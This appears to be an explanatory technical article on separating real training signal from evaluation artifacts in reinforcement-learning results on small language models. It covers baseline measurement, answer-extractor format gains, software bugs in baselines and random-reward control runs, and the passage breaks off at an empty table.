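# Separating training signal from elicitation artifacts in reinforcement learning results on small language models

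## What a reinforcement learning gain on a small model can consist of

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way of training language models on tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a computer program can tell whether an answer is correct. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. The name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular (Gupta and Joshi, *Checking the Checkers*, 2026).

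Much of the open research uses small models, with roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A typical paper reports that a new reward, dataset or algorithm raised such a model's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 30 percentage points. Other researchers have got similar gains from randomly assigned rewards, and from training on a single problem, so a higher score alone doesn't show what produced it. The *training signal* is the information in the reward or the data about which responses are better. An *elicitation artifact* is a gain that comes from bringing out what the model could already do, but that a paper wrongly credits to the training signal.

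### One step of training

Training starts from the *base model*, which here means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, whatever training it had earlier. The model receives a question with a known answer, such as the sum of the first ten odd numbers, and writes several responses. It draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its next-token probabilities, so the responses differ. In one it adds up the numbers, in another it squares ten, and in a third it makes a mistake halfway. An *answer extractor* then finds the final answer in each response, and a checker compares it with the known answer, 100. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

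By convention, the model writes its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that the extractor searches for. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (Dang and Ngo, 2025) requires the box in both the training reward and the final test, so a response that ends "so the sum is 100" without a box can earn nothing, even if the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average recognise only 86 to 93 percent of correct ones. A lucky guess in a box also earns full marks, because this kind of reward does not depend on the reasoning.

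The usual algorithm for turning rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It scores each response against the other responses to the same question. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean $\bar{r}$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Take eight responses, the number that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, sample for each question, and let two of them be correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the two correct responses and lowers the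 probability of every token in the six wrong ones. (Software that computes the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that question. If exactly one is right, its advantage is about +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced most strongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. The drawback, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the most instructive, then count for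 less.

The training objective has up to three parts, and only the clipped objective uses the reward, through the advantage. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio further once it has left a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, which introduces a bias of its own. The KL penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, normally the base model. Some studies also include an entropy term, which encourages the model to keep its next-token probabilities spread out. The KL penalty and the entropy term affect the model whether or not any response was correct.

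### The usual models, tests and budgets

Most of the disputed results concern Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Calling them "base models" is slightly misleading, because they have already been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a further round of pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, including code snippets, exam questions and question-answer pairs written by earlier Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4 percent on the MATH benchmark before any reinforcement learning.

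The common comparison models are Llama, a general-purpose family from Meta, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo matters because anyone can search its training data for test problems. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) released the full training data along with the weights for models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) points out that the leading open work on RLVR builds on models whose makers do not disclose their pretraining data, and it supplies a training set that its makers checked for overlap with their own pretraining data.

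MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems. AMC 2023 has 40 problems from an American school competition, and each year's AIME, a harder contest in the same series, has 30. One problem is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500, 2.5 on AMC and 3.3 on AIME. Wang and colleagues run AMC and AIME eight times and average the results, because scores from a single run on such short tests are unstable.

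Researchers use small models mostly because they are cheap to train. Dang and Ngo trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model within 24 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs) for $42, where comparable projects had spent thousands of dollars. *Tina* (2025) used two GPUs, and its comparison of learning rates cost an estimated $7 for training and $8 for evaluation. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight GPUs. At these prices, a university group can test an idea in a day, using weights that anyone can download, and can afford to repeat the run without it. This is why many of the doubtful claims, and the experiments that exposed them, come from work on small models.

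### Three claims in one number

Suppose a paper reports that its new reward improves a small model's reasoning by 20 points. That sentence contains three claims: the score rose, the new reward caused the rise, and the model can now do something it could not do before. Papers often treat these as one claim, although each needs its own evidence.

Measuring whether the score rose requires scoring the base model and the trained model with the same prompt, answer extractor and number of attempts.

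To tell whether the new reward caused the rise, a researcher needs more than the scores before and after training. They also need a *control run*, which is identical to the main training run except that the claimed ingredient is missing or replaced. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from true ones. Without the random-reward run, the whole 29.1-point gain would have seemed to come from the true rewards.

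A model has gained new ability if it can solve problems it couldn't solve before. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares a 7-billion Qwen2.5 model before and after RLVR on six benchmarks. On average, pass@1 rose from 0.379 to 0.510, while pass@64 rose only from 0.754 to 0.760. Training made the model much more reliable on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts the base model solved about as many problems as the trained one.

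Some controlled experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than shift probability among existing solutions. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), where the researchers controlled the pretraining and knew every elementary rule the model could have learned, reinforcement learning combined simple steps into complete new procedures. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also argues that such shifts cannot explain every observed gain. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the debate unresolved, which still seems right.

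The cause of a gain is a separate question from whether the model can solve new problems. A well-designed reward may cause an entire gain by teaching a model to settle on the right answer among several it already produces. This is a real effect of the training signal, and often a useful one, even if pass@64 stays flat. Conversely, a model may learn to solve new problems because it trained for longer, while the paper credits a new loss function. An artifact arises when a gain is credited to the wrong cause, so not every case of elicitation is an artifact.

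### Where else the points can come from

Six other sources can produce a gain that looks like the work of the named ingredient.

- The base model may be under-measured, so that the trained model's score rises from a floor that was never real. Liu and colleagues scored the same untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at anything from 0.0 to 69.0 percent on MATH-500 by changing only the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers and found that most of them put the base model well below its official or standardised scores. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, add that some comparisons allow the trained model more attempts.

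- The model may learn the answer format. It then writes answers where the extractor looks for them, and answers it could already work out start to count; this part of a rise is the *format gain*. With a short GRPO run on a 1.5-billion Qwen model, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, raised the share of responses with the required wrapper from 0.092 to 0.533. Accuracy under strict scoring went from 0.050 to 0.175, but accuracy with the format ignored changed much less.

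- Training may strengthen habits the model already had. Every token in a favoured response gets the same push, so a style of working spreads along with the answers, and if that style suits the test, the score rises. Shao and colleagues identified one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math, writing out code without running it, which rose from 65 percent of responses to over 90 percent under rewards unrelated to correctness.

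- Entropy and regularization effects can change a model's answers without any information about which answers are right. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and regularization covers terms such as the KL penalty that restrain the training. Wang and colleagues got a rise of 27.4 points on MATH-500 from the entropy term alone. That term spreads probabilities out, yet Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that clipping under uninformative rewards concentrates them, and that concentration by itself is not enough to improve a model. No simple rule that more or less entropy is better fits both results.

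- Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in earlier training data, lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out. Reinforcement learning can make the recall more reliable. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) makes contamination the main suspect behind unreliable results in this field, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the switch from reasoning to memorised answers to particular layers of the network.

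- Chance can favour one run over another. A *training seed* fixes the random choices of a run, and a lucky seed on a 30-problem test can pass for a better method. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which compares three rewards on a 0.8-billion model over three seeds, the order of the two best rewards depends on the seed.

The sources of a gain overlap, so they can't simply be measured separately and subtracted. The clearest overlap is between an under-measured base model and answer format. If a bad prompt keeps the untrained model from boxing its answers, the baseline is lower, and when the model boxes them after training, the same points appear as a format gain. Subtracting both would count those points twice. Contamination and habit are also hard to separate, because reciting a memorised solution is one of the habits that training can strengthen.

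The effects of better reasoning and better formatting also multiply. Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 60 percent of problems and writes 60 percent of those answers in a format the extractor can read. Its score is 36 percent. Perfect formatting alone would raise the score to 60 percent, a gain of 24 points. Better reasoning alone, with right answers on 75 percent of problems, would raise it to 45 percent, a gain of 9 points. Both together would raise it to 75 percent, a gain of 39 points, which is more than the 33 points from adding the separate gains. The improvement in reasoning adds 9 points if it is counted before the formatting and 15 if it is counted after, and neither figure is the single correct measure of its contribution.

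In real experiments, the gains from separate control runs can also add up to more than the full gain. Besides the random reward, Shao and colleagues tried a reward for correct format only, which raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 13.8 points. Together with the 21.4 points from random rewards, that makes 35.2, more than the 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Presumably the random-reward run also taught the model, or at least allowed it, to box more of its answers. A control run therefore measures the effect of one ingredient with everything else in the recipe held fixed, and that effect can change with the prompt, the base model or the rest of the recipe.

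## Scoring the untrained and the trained model on equal terms

A score can rise after training because the model changed, or because the measurement suited one model better than the other. Telling these apart takes less compute than any other check, because it needs only the two models or their saved responses, and no new training run. Several of the best-known results in the field look much weaker after this check.

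### The baseline

An untrained model's score depends on several evaluation settings as well as its weights. The prompt includes any instructions and, for many models, a *chat template*, a fixed wrapper that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. It may also include a few solved problems, which is called *few-shot* prompting; a prompt without examples is called *zero-shot*. The *temperature* sets how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. The token limit cuts off long responses, and a response cut off before its final answer scores zero.

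Identical settings do not quite put the trained and untrained models on equal terms, because reinforcement learning adapts a model to the settings used in training. Over a few hundred steps, the model learns to finish within the token limit and to box its answer when given the training prompt. The untrained model has had no such training. In *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), almost every response from the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B ran to the 2,048-token limit.

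Du and colleagues scored a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, with and without worked examples in the prompt, on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, zero-shot | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Untrained, few-shot | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Trained, zero-shot | 76.0 | 61.4 |
| Trained, few-shot | 73.2 | 45.0 |

Training appears to add 25 points on MATH-500 when both models get a zero-shot prompt, but nothing when both get a few-shot prompt, because the examples help the untrained model and hurt the trained one. The fairest comparison is probably to give each model its own best prompt, provided the researchers choose the prompts using problems outside the test. Training then adds 16 points on MATH-500 and about 1 on GSM8K, where a few examples in the prompt raise the untrained model's score nearly as much as training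 does.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu applied roughly this standard to seven papers with mostly low baselines in their essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (May 2025). They took reference scores for the untrained models from Qwen's releases or from *A Sober Look*, a standardised re-evaluation of published models. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the reference score for the untrained one. They list mundane causes for the low baselines: awkward answer formats, weak parsing, temperatures other than the recommended ones, different token limits and no worked examples.

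According to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the essay, researchers in one of the seven papers rewarded a model for its own confidence and tested it on GSM8K in a format the untrained model could not follow. The untrained model did better than the trained one when both used the usual `\boxed{}` format. In another paper, the researchers sampled at temperature zero, although Qwen3's documentation warns that this degrades the model.

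The arithmetic is easiest to follow for the experiments of Shao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with many different rewards. They reported that the untrained model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, using Qwen's default system prompt and no worked examples. Chandak and colleagues compared this with the 64.3 percent reported in *A Sober Look*. SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, two other reinforcement learning projects, got 63.6 and 64.8 percent for the same model, so more than one laboratory had found a score near the higher figure. The table uses the gains from the June 2025 version of Shao and colleagues' paper, which differ slightly from those in the essay.

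| Reward in training | Reported base score | Standard base score | Score after training | Gain over reported base | Gain over standard base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any boxed answer | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | +13.8 | −1.1 |
| Random | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.5 | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Model's own majority answer | 49.4 | 64.3 | 76.5 | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | +29.1 | +14.2 |

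Random rewards produce about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards when measured against the reported baseline, but less than half when measured against the standard baseline. The gain from rewarding any boxed answer disappears against the standard baseline. The 7.7-point gap between random and correct rewards is the same with either baseline, because it is the difference between two trained models' scores.

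The last column is only a rough guide because it subtracts a score in one evaluation set-up from a score in another. A better prompt or parser might also have raised the trained models' scores, in which case the true gains would be larger than the column suggests. Checking this would require rescoring all the models in a single set-up, which Chandak and colleagues did not do. They end by asking researchers to publish the trained weights and the individual responses behind each score. Their essay shows that the published evidence for the gains was weak, but the gains may still have been real.

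*A Sober Look* also acknowledges that it used zero-shot prompts while Qwen's releases used few-shot ones, so comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with Qwen's official figure is not fully fair. It argues that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. That seems right for claims about reasoning ability. The argument has less force against claims about what caused a gain, since a reward can produce a gain that a better prompt would also have produced.

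*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, published by the Spurious Rewards team in June 2025, is a reply of sorts to the criticism. The team accepts that prompt sensitivity leads papers to report different baselines for the same model, but maintains that its own results hold under several prompts. It also released its trained models, which makes the missing rescoring possible.

The team's post also reports prompting the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with `\lipsum` text, the dummy Latin used as filler in typesetting, with the question inserted into it. The model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with Qwen's default prompt, and higher than with the prompts from SimpleRL-Zoo and *A Sober Look*. If the starting point was the same 49.4 percent, the model scored about 69 percent with the filler, within two points of its score after 300 steps of training on random rewards. Adding a sentence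 that proposed solving the problem in Python raised the score by 15.0 points on the same model and by 24.2 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Dummy Latin contains no mathematics and no instruction about boxing the answer, so any ability it brought out was already in the model. The result also suggests that 64.3 is one of several reasonable baseline scores, not the true one. When a model is this sensitive to its prompt, a gain of 15 or 20 points means little until the researchers score the untrained model under a handful of prompts.

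Scores seem to vary less with the test setup for models that have already had long reasoning training. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied minor settings for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from solutions written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. Moving the instruction from after the question to before it changed AIME scores by less than 2 points. Switching between public copies of the AIME problems, which differ in how they describe figures, changed scores by up to 3.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, changing the order of the options and the position of the right answer mostly shifted scores by more than 5 points, and some evaluation programs always put the right answer first. These effects are too small to explain a 20-point gain, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two methods that score 3 points apart.

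### The answer extractor

Even when the prompt is fair to both models, the program that extracts their answers can still favour one of them. Lyu's study, from October 2026, isolates this effect by scoring the same responses with two different extractors. The responses came from released pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained from it by RLVR with no other training in between, and both models answered the same questions. Lyu scored every response once with a *harness extractor*, copied from public evaluation or training code, and once with a *fixed extractor*, written for the study to accept a clearly stated answer whether it is in a box or in the text.

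One question from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it ended with the letter B in a box. Both are right, but a harness extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the base model wrong. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the trained model led by 30.6 points with that extractor and by 9.8 points when the same responses were scored with the fixed extractor.

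Lyu's definitions turn the example into a measurement. The *reported gain*, $G_h$, is the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's when the harness extractor reads both. The *fixed-extractor gain*, $G_f$, is the same difference when the fixed extractor reads both. The format gain is what remains when the second is subtracted from the first, and the *format share* is the fraction of the reported gain that it makes up:

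$$\text{format share} = \frac{G_h - G_f}{G_h}$$

In the example, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68 percent. To pool many comparisons, Lyu divides the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains, so that a comparison with almost no gain cannot greatly change the result.

The fixed extractor looks for six answer formats in order, starting with a boxed letter and then phrases such as "the answer is B". If it finds none of them, it counts the response as wrong. Excluding these responses would be worse, because a model's measured accuracy could then rise if the extractor failed mostly on hard questions.

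The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics (ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro). Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons in which the harness extractor gave a clearly positive gain and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates for both models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the harness extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share was 82 percent (95 percent interval, 77 to 87).

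The reason is that the trained models boxed their answers more often. On these tests, 58 percent of their readable responses contained a box, against 27 percent of the base models'. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed 96 to 97 percent of their readable answers, and the extractors that read only boxes gave almost no format gain. The tests that showed the problem were all outside mathematics and all multiple-choice, so Lyu could not tell whether it came from applying the mathematical habit of reading only boxed answers to other subjects or from the multiple-choice format.

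Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the 82 percent might reflect its errors. To check this, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key, the name of the model that produced each response or any extractor's output, and a third resolved their disagreements. Their readings put the format share at 77 percent. They agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6 percent of the responses in which it had found an answer. They also found answers it had missed in about a tenth of all responses. Those answers were correct more often when they came from trained models, which is why the format share is lower than 82 percent. No person has checked the responses.

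In the ARC-Challenge example, the correction goes the other way. The base model often wrote its chosen option on a separate line, in a form that the fixed extractor doesn't accept. When language models graded both models' answers to 80 questions, the base and trained models each scored 90 percent. So even the 9.8 points that remained after the first correction may be mostly due to answer format.

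The choice among public extractors matters just as much. On the same ARC-Challenge responses, two extractors that read only boxed answers gave a gain of 30.6 points. The extractor from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code, which also accepts letters in the text, gave a gain of 1.0. A fourth, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", gave a loss of 1.8. Across all 112 combinations of model pair, test and prompt, the median difference between the largest and smallest gains was 15 points. A reader therefore can't learn much about the models from a gain of 15 points without knowing which extractor produced it.

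Lyu also surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models, which report 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside the training domain. For 13 of these, a program extracted the answer from generated text. For one, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, which requires no extraction. The releases don't specify the method for the other three. A format gain could therefore affect most of the published results, but Lyu measured none of them directly. The prompts and the choice of box-reading extractors for these tests were Lyu's own. SimpleRL-Zoo evaluated its models with a script that also accepts letters in the text. With an extractor of that kind, the format share is 56 percent, compared with 83 to 85 percent for the two extractors that read only boxes.

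The result may not extend to larger models. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the DAPO recipe, the format share was 2.1 percent, with an interval from −18.5 to 19.9. Lyu had stated beforehand that a share below 40 percent on this pair would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters and below. The larger base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to, and its trained version rarely did so when not asked, so there was little difference for an extractor to detect. One pair is not enough to tell whether size, the recipe or the base model is responsible.

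Changing the prompt can also change the format share greatly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on MMLU, the share was 88 and 86 percent under the study's two prompts but 31 percent under a third prompt, used in a pilot. With the pilot prompt, 45 percent of the base model's responses had no readable answer, compared with 24 percent of the trained model's. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8 and 56.7 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from giving a readable answer more often. The format share does not count this as a format gain, but it is hardly better reasoning either, so a low format share does not prove that a model has learned to solve more problems.

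Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, found a large format gain in mathematics, where Lyu found almost none. The results differ because Chang et al. requested a different format, with the final answer after four hash signs instead of in a box. They trained small models on GSM8K with a reward that required this marker. A *strict* scorer accepted only the first answer after the marker. A *lenient* scorer did the same but used the last number in the response when the marker was missing.

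For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict score rose from 11.1 to 75.4 percent, a gain of 64.3 points. The lenient score rose by 4.6 points, from about 71 percent. Before training, the model was already writing the right number for most of the problems that the strict scorer marked wrong. Rewording the request raised the untrained model's strict score to 54.4 percent, and one worked example raised it to 55.5, so two thirds of the apparent gain was available without training. When Chang and colleagues trained without requiring the marker, the strict gain shrank from about 63 points to about 7.

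A lenient scorer makes mistakes too, because the last number in a response is not always the answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had people judge 625 responses from three experiments. Based on these judgments, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 2 to 5 points in correct answers. The sample was too small to show whether the answers improved at all, since the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from −27 to +30 points. It does show that the strict score exaggerated the improvement by at least 34 points. OLMo-2-7B still showed a modest gain under lenient scoring, improving by about 20 points on the strict scale and about 4 on the lenient one in each of three training runs.

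The bias can also run against the trained model. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B put an answer after the hash signs in 95 percent of its responses when asked to. After training with boxed answers, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four runs out of five, and nearly all the responses without hash signs had a box instead. A scorer that accepted only hash signs would have recorded this as a large loss of mathematical ability. A scorer that accepts another format only when the requested one is missing would still miss some correct answers. In 67 of 500 MATH-500 responses from a model trained on the hash format, the box held the right value and the hash signs preceded a wrong one. In one of these, the model derived −50 and then reported 50.

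Evidence from inside the network is consistent with this. Du and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through training with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that grew stronger responded to paragraph breaks, formula delimiters, the starts of new steps and arithmetic operators. The features that faded included some for the objects and units in the problem.

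Du and colleagues tested whether the stronger features caused the gain by adding them to the untrained model's activity as it generated text. The untrained model's strict accuracy rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the trained model. Its accuracy with the format ignored rose from 27.5 to 33.3 percent, compared with 30.8 percent for the trained model, and the uncertainty on these figures is too large to tell them apart. The intervention therefore reproduced the effect of a short training run, and most of that effect was improved formatting.

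About 86 percent of the total strengthening of features occurred in the first 50 steps. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy with the format ignored rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. The model learned the format first and improved at the mathematics later and more slowly. Short runs, which are all that many small-model studies have the compute for, are therefore the most prone to this artifact.

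A researcher who has saved the responses can check all this by rescoring them on a laptop with a second extractor. Lyu suggests an even earlier warning sign, the share of the *untrained* model's responses in which the extractor finds any answer. If that share is low, part of any later gain will probably come from better formatting.

### The rival method

Many papers compare a new method with an established training recipe as well as with the untrained model. The established recipe then needs the same care as the new method. If a software fault weakens it, the new method looks better than it is, and the scores alone don't reveal the fault. Checking for such a fault requires training a model, but only with the established recipe.

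Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the reported advantage of *mixed-policy* methods to two bugs in widely used open-source software. These methods blend or alternate reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, here by DeepSeek-R1. The established recipe completes SFT before starting reinforcement learning. Papers on five mixed-policy methods had reported better results than SFT alone or this two-stage recipe.

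The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over several processors. When a batch of examples doesn't fit in memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) for each, and adds the gradients up before updating the model. To save more memory, users can move the optimizer, which performs the update, from the graphics processor to the main processor. When they did, DeepSpeed passed on only the first micro-batch's gradient. With eight micro-batches, the model would have learned from an eighth of its data. The bug didn't cause crashes, and it had been in the code since September 2024. It affected users of TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, three popular training packages built on DeepSpeed.

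The smaller bug was that OpenRLHF averaged the SFT loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results, instead of averaging over all the tokens in the batch. If one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, the correct average is (200 + 900)/1000 = 1.1. OpenRLHF's method gives 1.5, because it counts each token in the small mini-batch nine times as much as a token in the large one.

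Limozin and colleagues then fixed the bugs one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT, with three seeds for each version. They averaged the scores over six tests.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate implementation | 53.8 |

The last row makes the diagnosis convincing, because the repaired software matches verl, a package that does not use DeepSpeed. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the optimizer bug weakened only the baselines. In one other case, unusual settings weakened the baseline. The baseline for a method called SRFT had used one-tenth the learning rate and twice the batch size of comparable papers. With more usual settings, it improved by 5.5 points, and SRFT's lead fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

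With SFT working properly, the two-stage recipe averaged 57.0 percent on six mathematics tests, 3.8 points above SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. It still reached 55.6 percent with 50 reinforcement learning steps instead of 500. On Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on much less mathematics than the Qwen model, it beat the best mixed-policy method by 22.2 points. SRFT still scored higher on tests outside mathematics, with 62.5 percent against 59.9 for the two-stage recipe.

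The scoring in these comparisons is not fully equal either. Limozin and colleagues retrained two of the five methods themselves, with one seed each, and took the scores of the other three from the original papers. Their own run of LUFFY averaged 46.3 percent, while its paper reports 50.1, so differences in set-up can plainly shift scores by a few points, and a lead of 3.8 is not far outside that range. The 22-point lead on Llama is much harder to explain this way. Limozin and colleagues also had to assume that the baselines for two of the methods came from the faulty software, because the papers did not give the full configuration. Nobody had tried mixed-policy training on top of a sound SFT stage, so the methods may still improve results there.

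## Retraining with rewards that carry no information

Suppose both models have had a fair test and the trained one still scores 20 points higher. To find out whether the reward produced those points, a researcher needs a control run. The most direct one replaces the reward under study with a *random reward*, which depends on a coin toss instead of the response. The run with the reward under study is the *main arm*, and the control run is the *random arm*, which is like the placebo group in a drug trial.

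A *spurious reward* has little, no or negative correlation with correctness, and a random reward is the extreme case. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend training runs with spurious rewards as a standard diagnostic control.

### Setting up the random arm

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, each training step began with 64 questions from DeepScaleR, a public set of math problems. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and GRPO updated it without a KL penalty or an entropy term. The random arm changed only the reward, giving each response a 1 with probability one half regardless of its content. The questions, sampling, learning rate and number of steps stayed the same. A run took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so adding one random arm to a study with one main run doubles the training compute.

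Rewards assigned by coin toss still change the model. If four responses to a question receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and GRPO makes the first and third responses more likely and the other two less likely. Before clipping, these updates cancel on average, because swapping every 0 and 1 reverses the update. But a single run uses only one sequence of tosses, so the model can still end up far from where it started.

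The random arm is useful because its reward cannot leak the answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by comparing two hypothetical runs. Both have the same coin tosses and random sampling choices, but one has a correct answer key and the other a key full of errors. Training never uses the key, so the two models produce the same responses, receive the same updates and finish with identical weights. A gain in the random arm must therefore come from something other than the answer key, such as the questions, the instructions in the prompt or the model's existing tendencies.

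Both arms need the same questions and instructions, because these can affect the result. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on two sets of prompts: 100 mathematics problems, and 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the model improved after training on mathematics, but after training on WildChat it hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. The two sets differ in both size and subject, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

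Even the wording around the question can determine whether training with random rewards raises a model's score. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a version of OLMo-2-7B with random rewards, using 32 seeds for each condition. The model started at 20.5 percent on a set of arithmetic problems. The best run ended at 68.5 percent when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. When the whole prompt was random, every score recorded during training stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent.

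Replacing the reward also changes how many questions lead to an update. With true rewards, a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong produces no update. With a fair coin and 16 responses, all the rewards come out equal for only one in 32,768 questions on average, so the random arm also trains on the easiest and hardest questions. Shuffling the true rewards among the responses to the same question would be a closer match. Each question would keep the same number of positive rewards, although that number would still carry information about how hard the question is for the model.

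The frequency of updates doesn't seem to matter much for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues gave random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, and the model gained 15 to 20 points on MATH-500 in each case, though at different speeds. At 0.001, only about one question in 63 has any rewarded response, so roughly one question per training step contributes to the update. At zero, the model did not change because every advantage is zero.

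### Between true and random rewards

Shao and colleagues also tried three rewards that remove only part of the information. One was a majority-vote reward, for which they had the untrained model answer each question 64 times and used its most common answer as the label. This removes the outside answer key but still favours the answers the model gives most often, which are often right. Another was a format reward, which ignores the content of the answer and goes to any response with something inside `\boxed{}`.

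For the incorrect-label reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the questions on which the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave this wrong answer. This reward still carries information. A response has to contain a readable answer to earn it, and many of the wrong labels are close to the right value, so much of the reasoning behind them may be sound. A few are variants of the correct answer that the answer extractor failed to recognise, as Shao and colleagues point out in their slides. This arm also trains on different questions from the others, and choosing them requires the answer key. It is therefore a less clean control than the random arm.

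| Reward | What earns it | What the reward depends on | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
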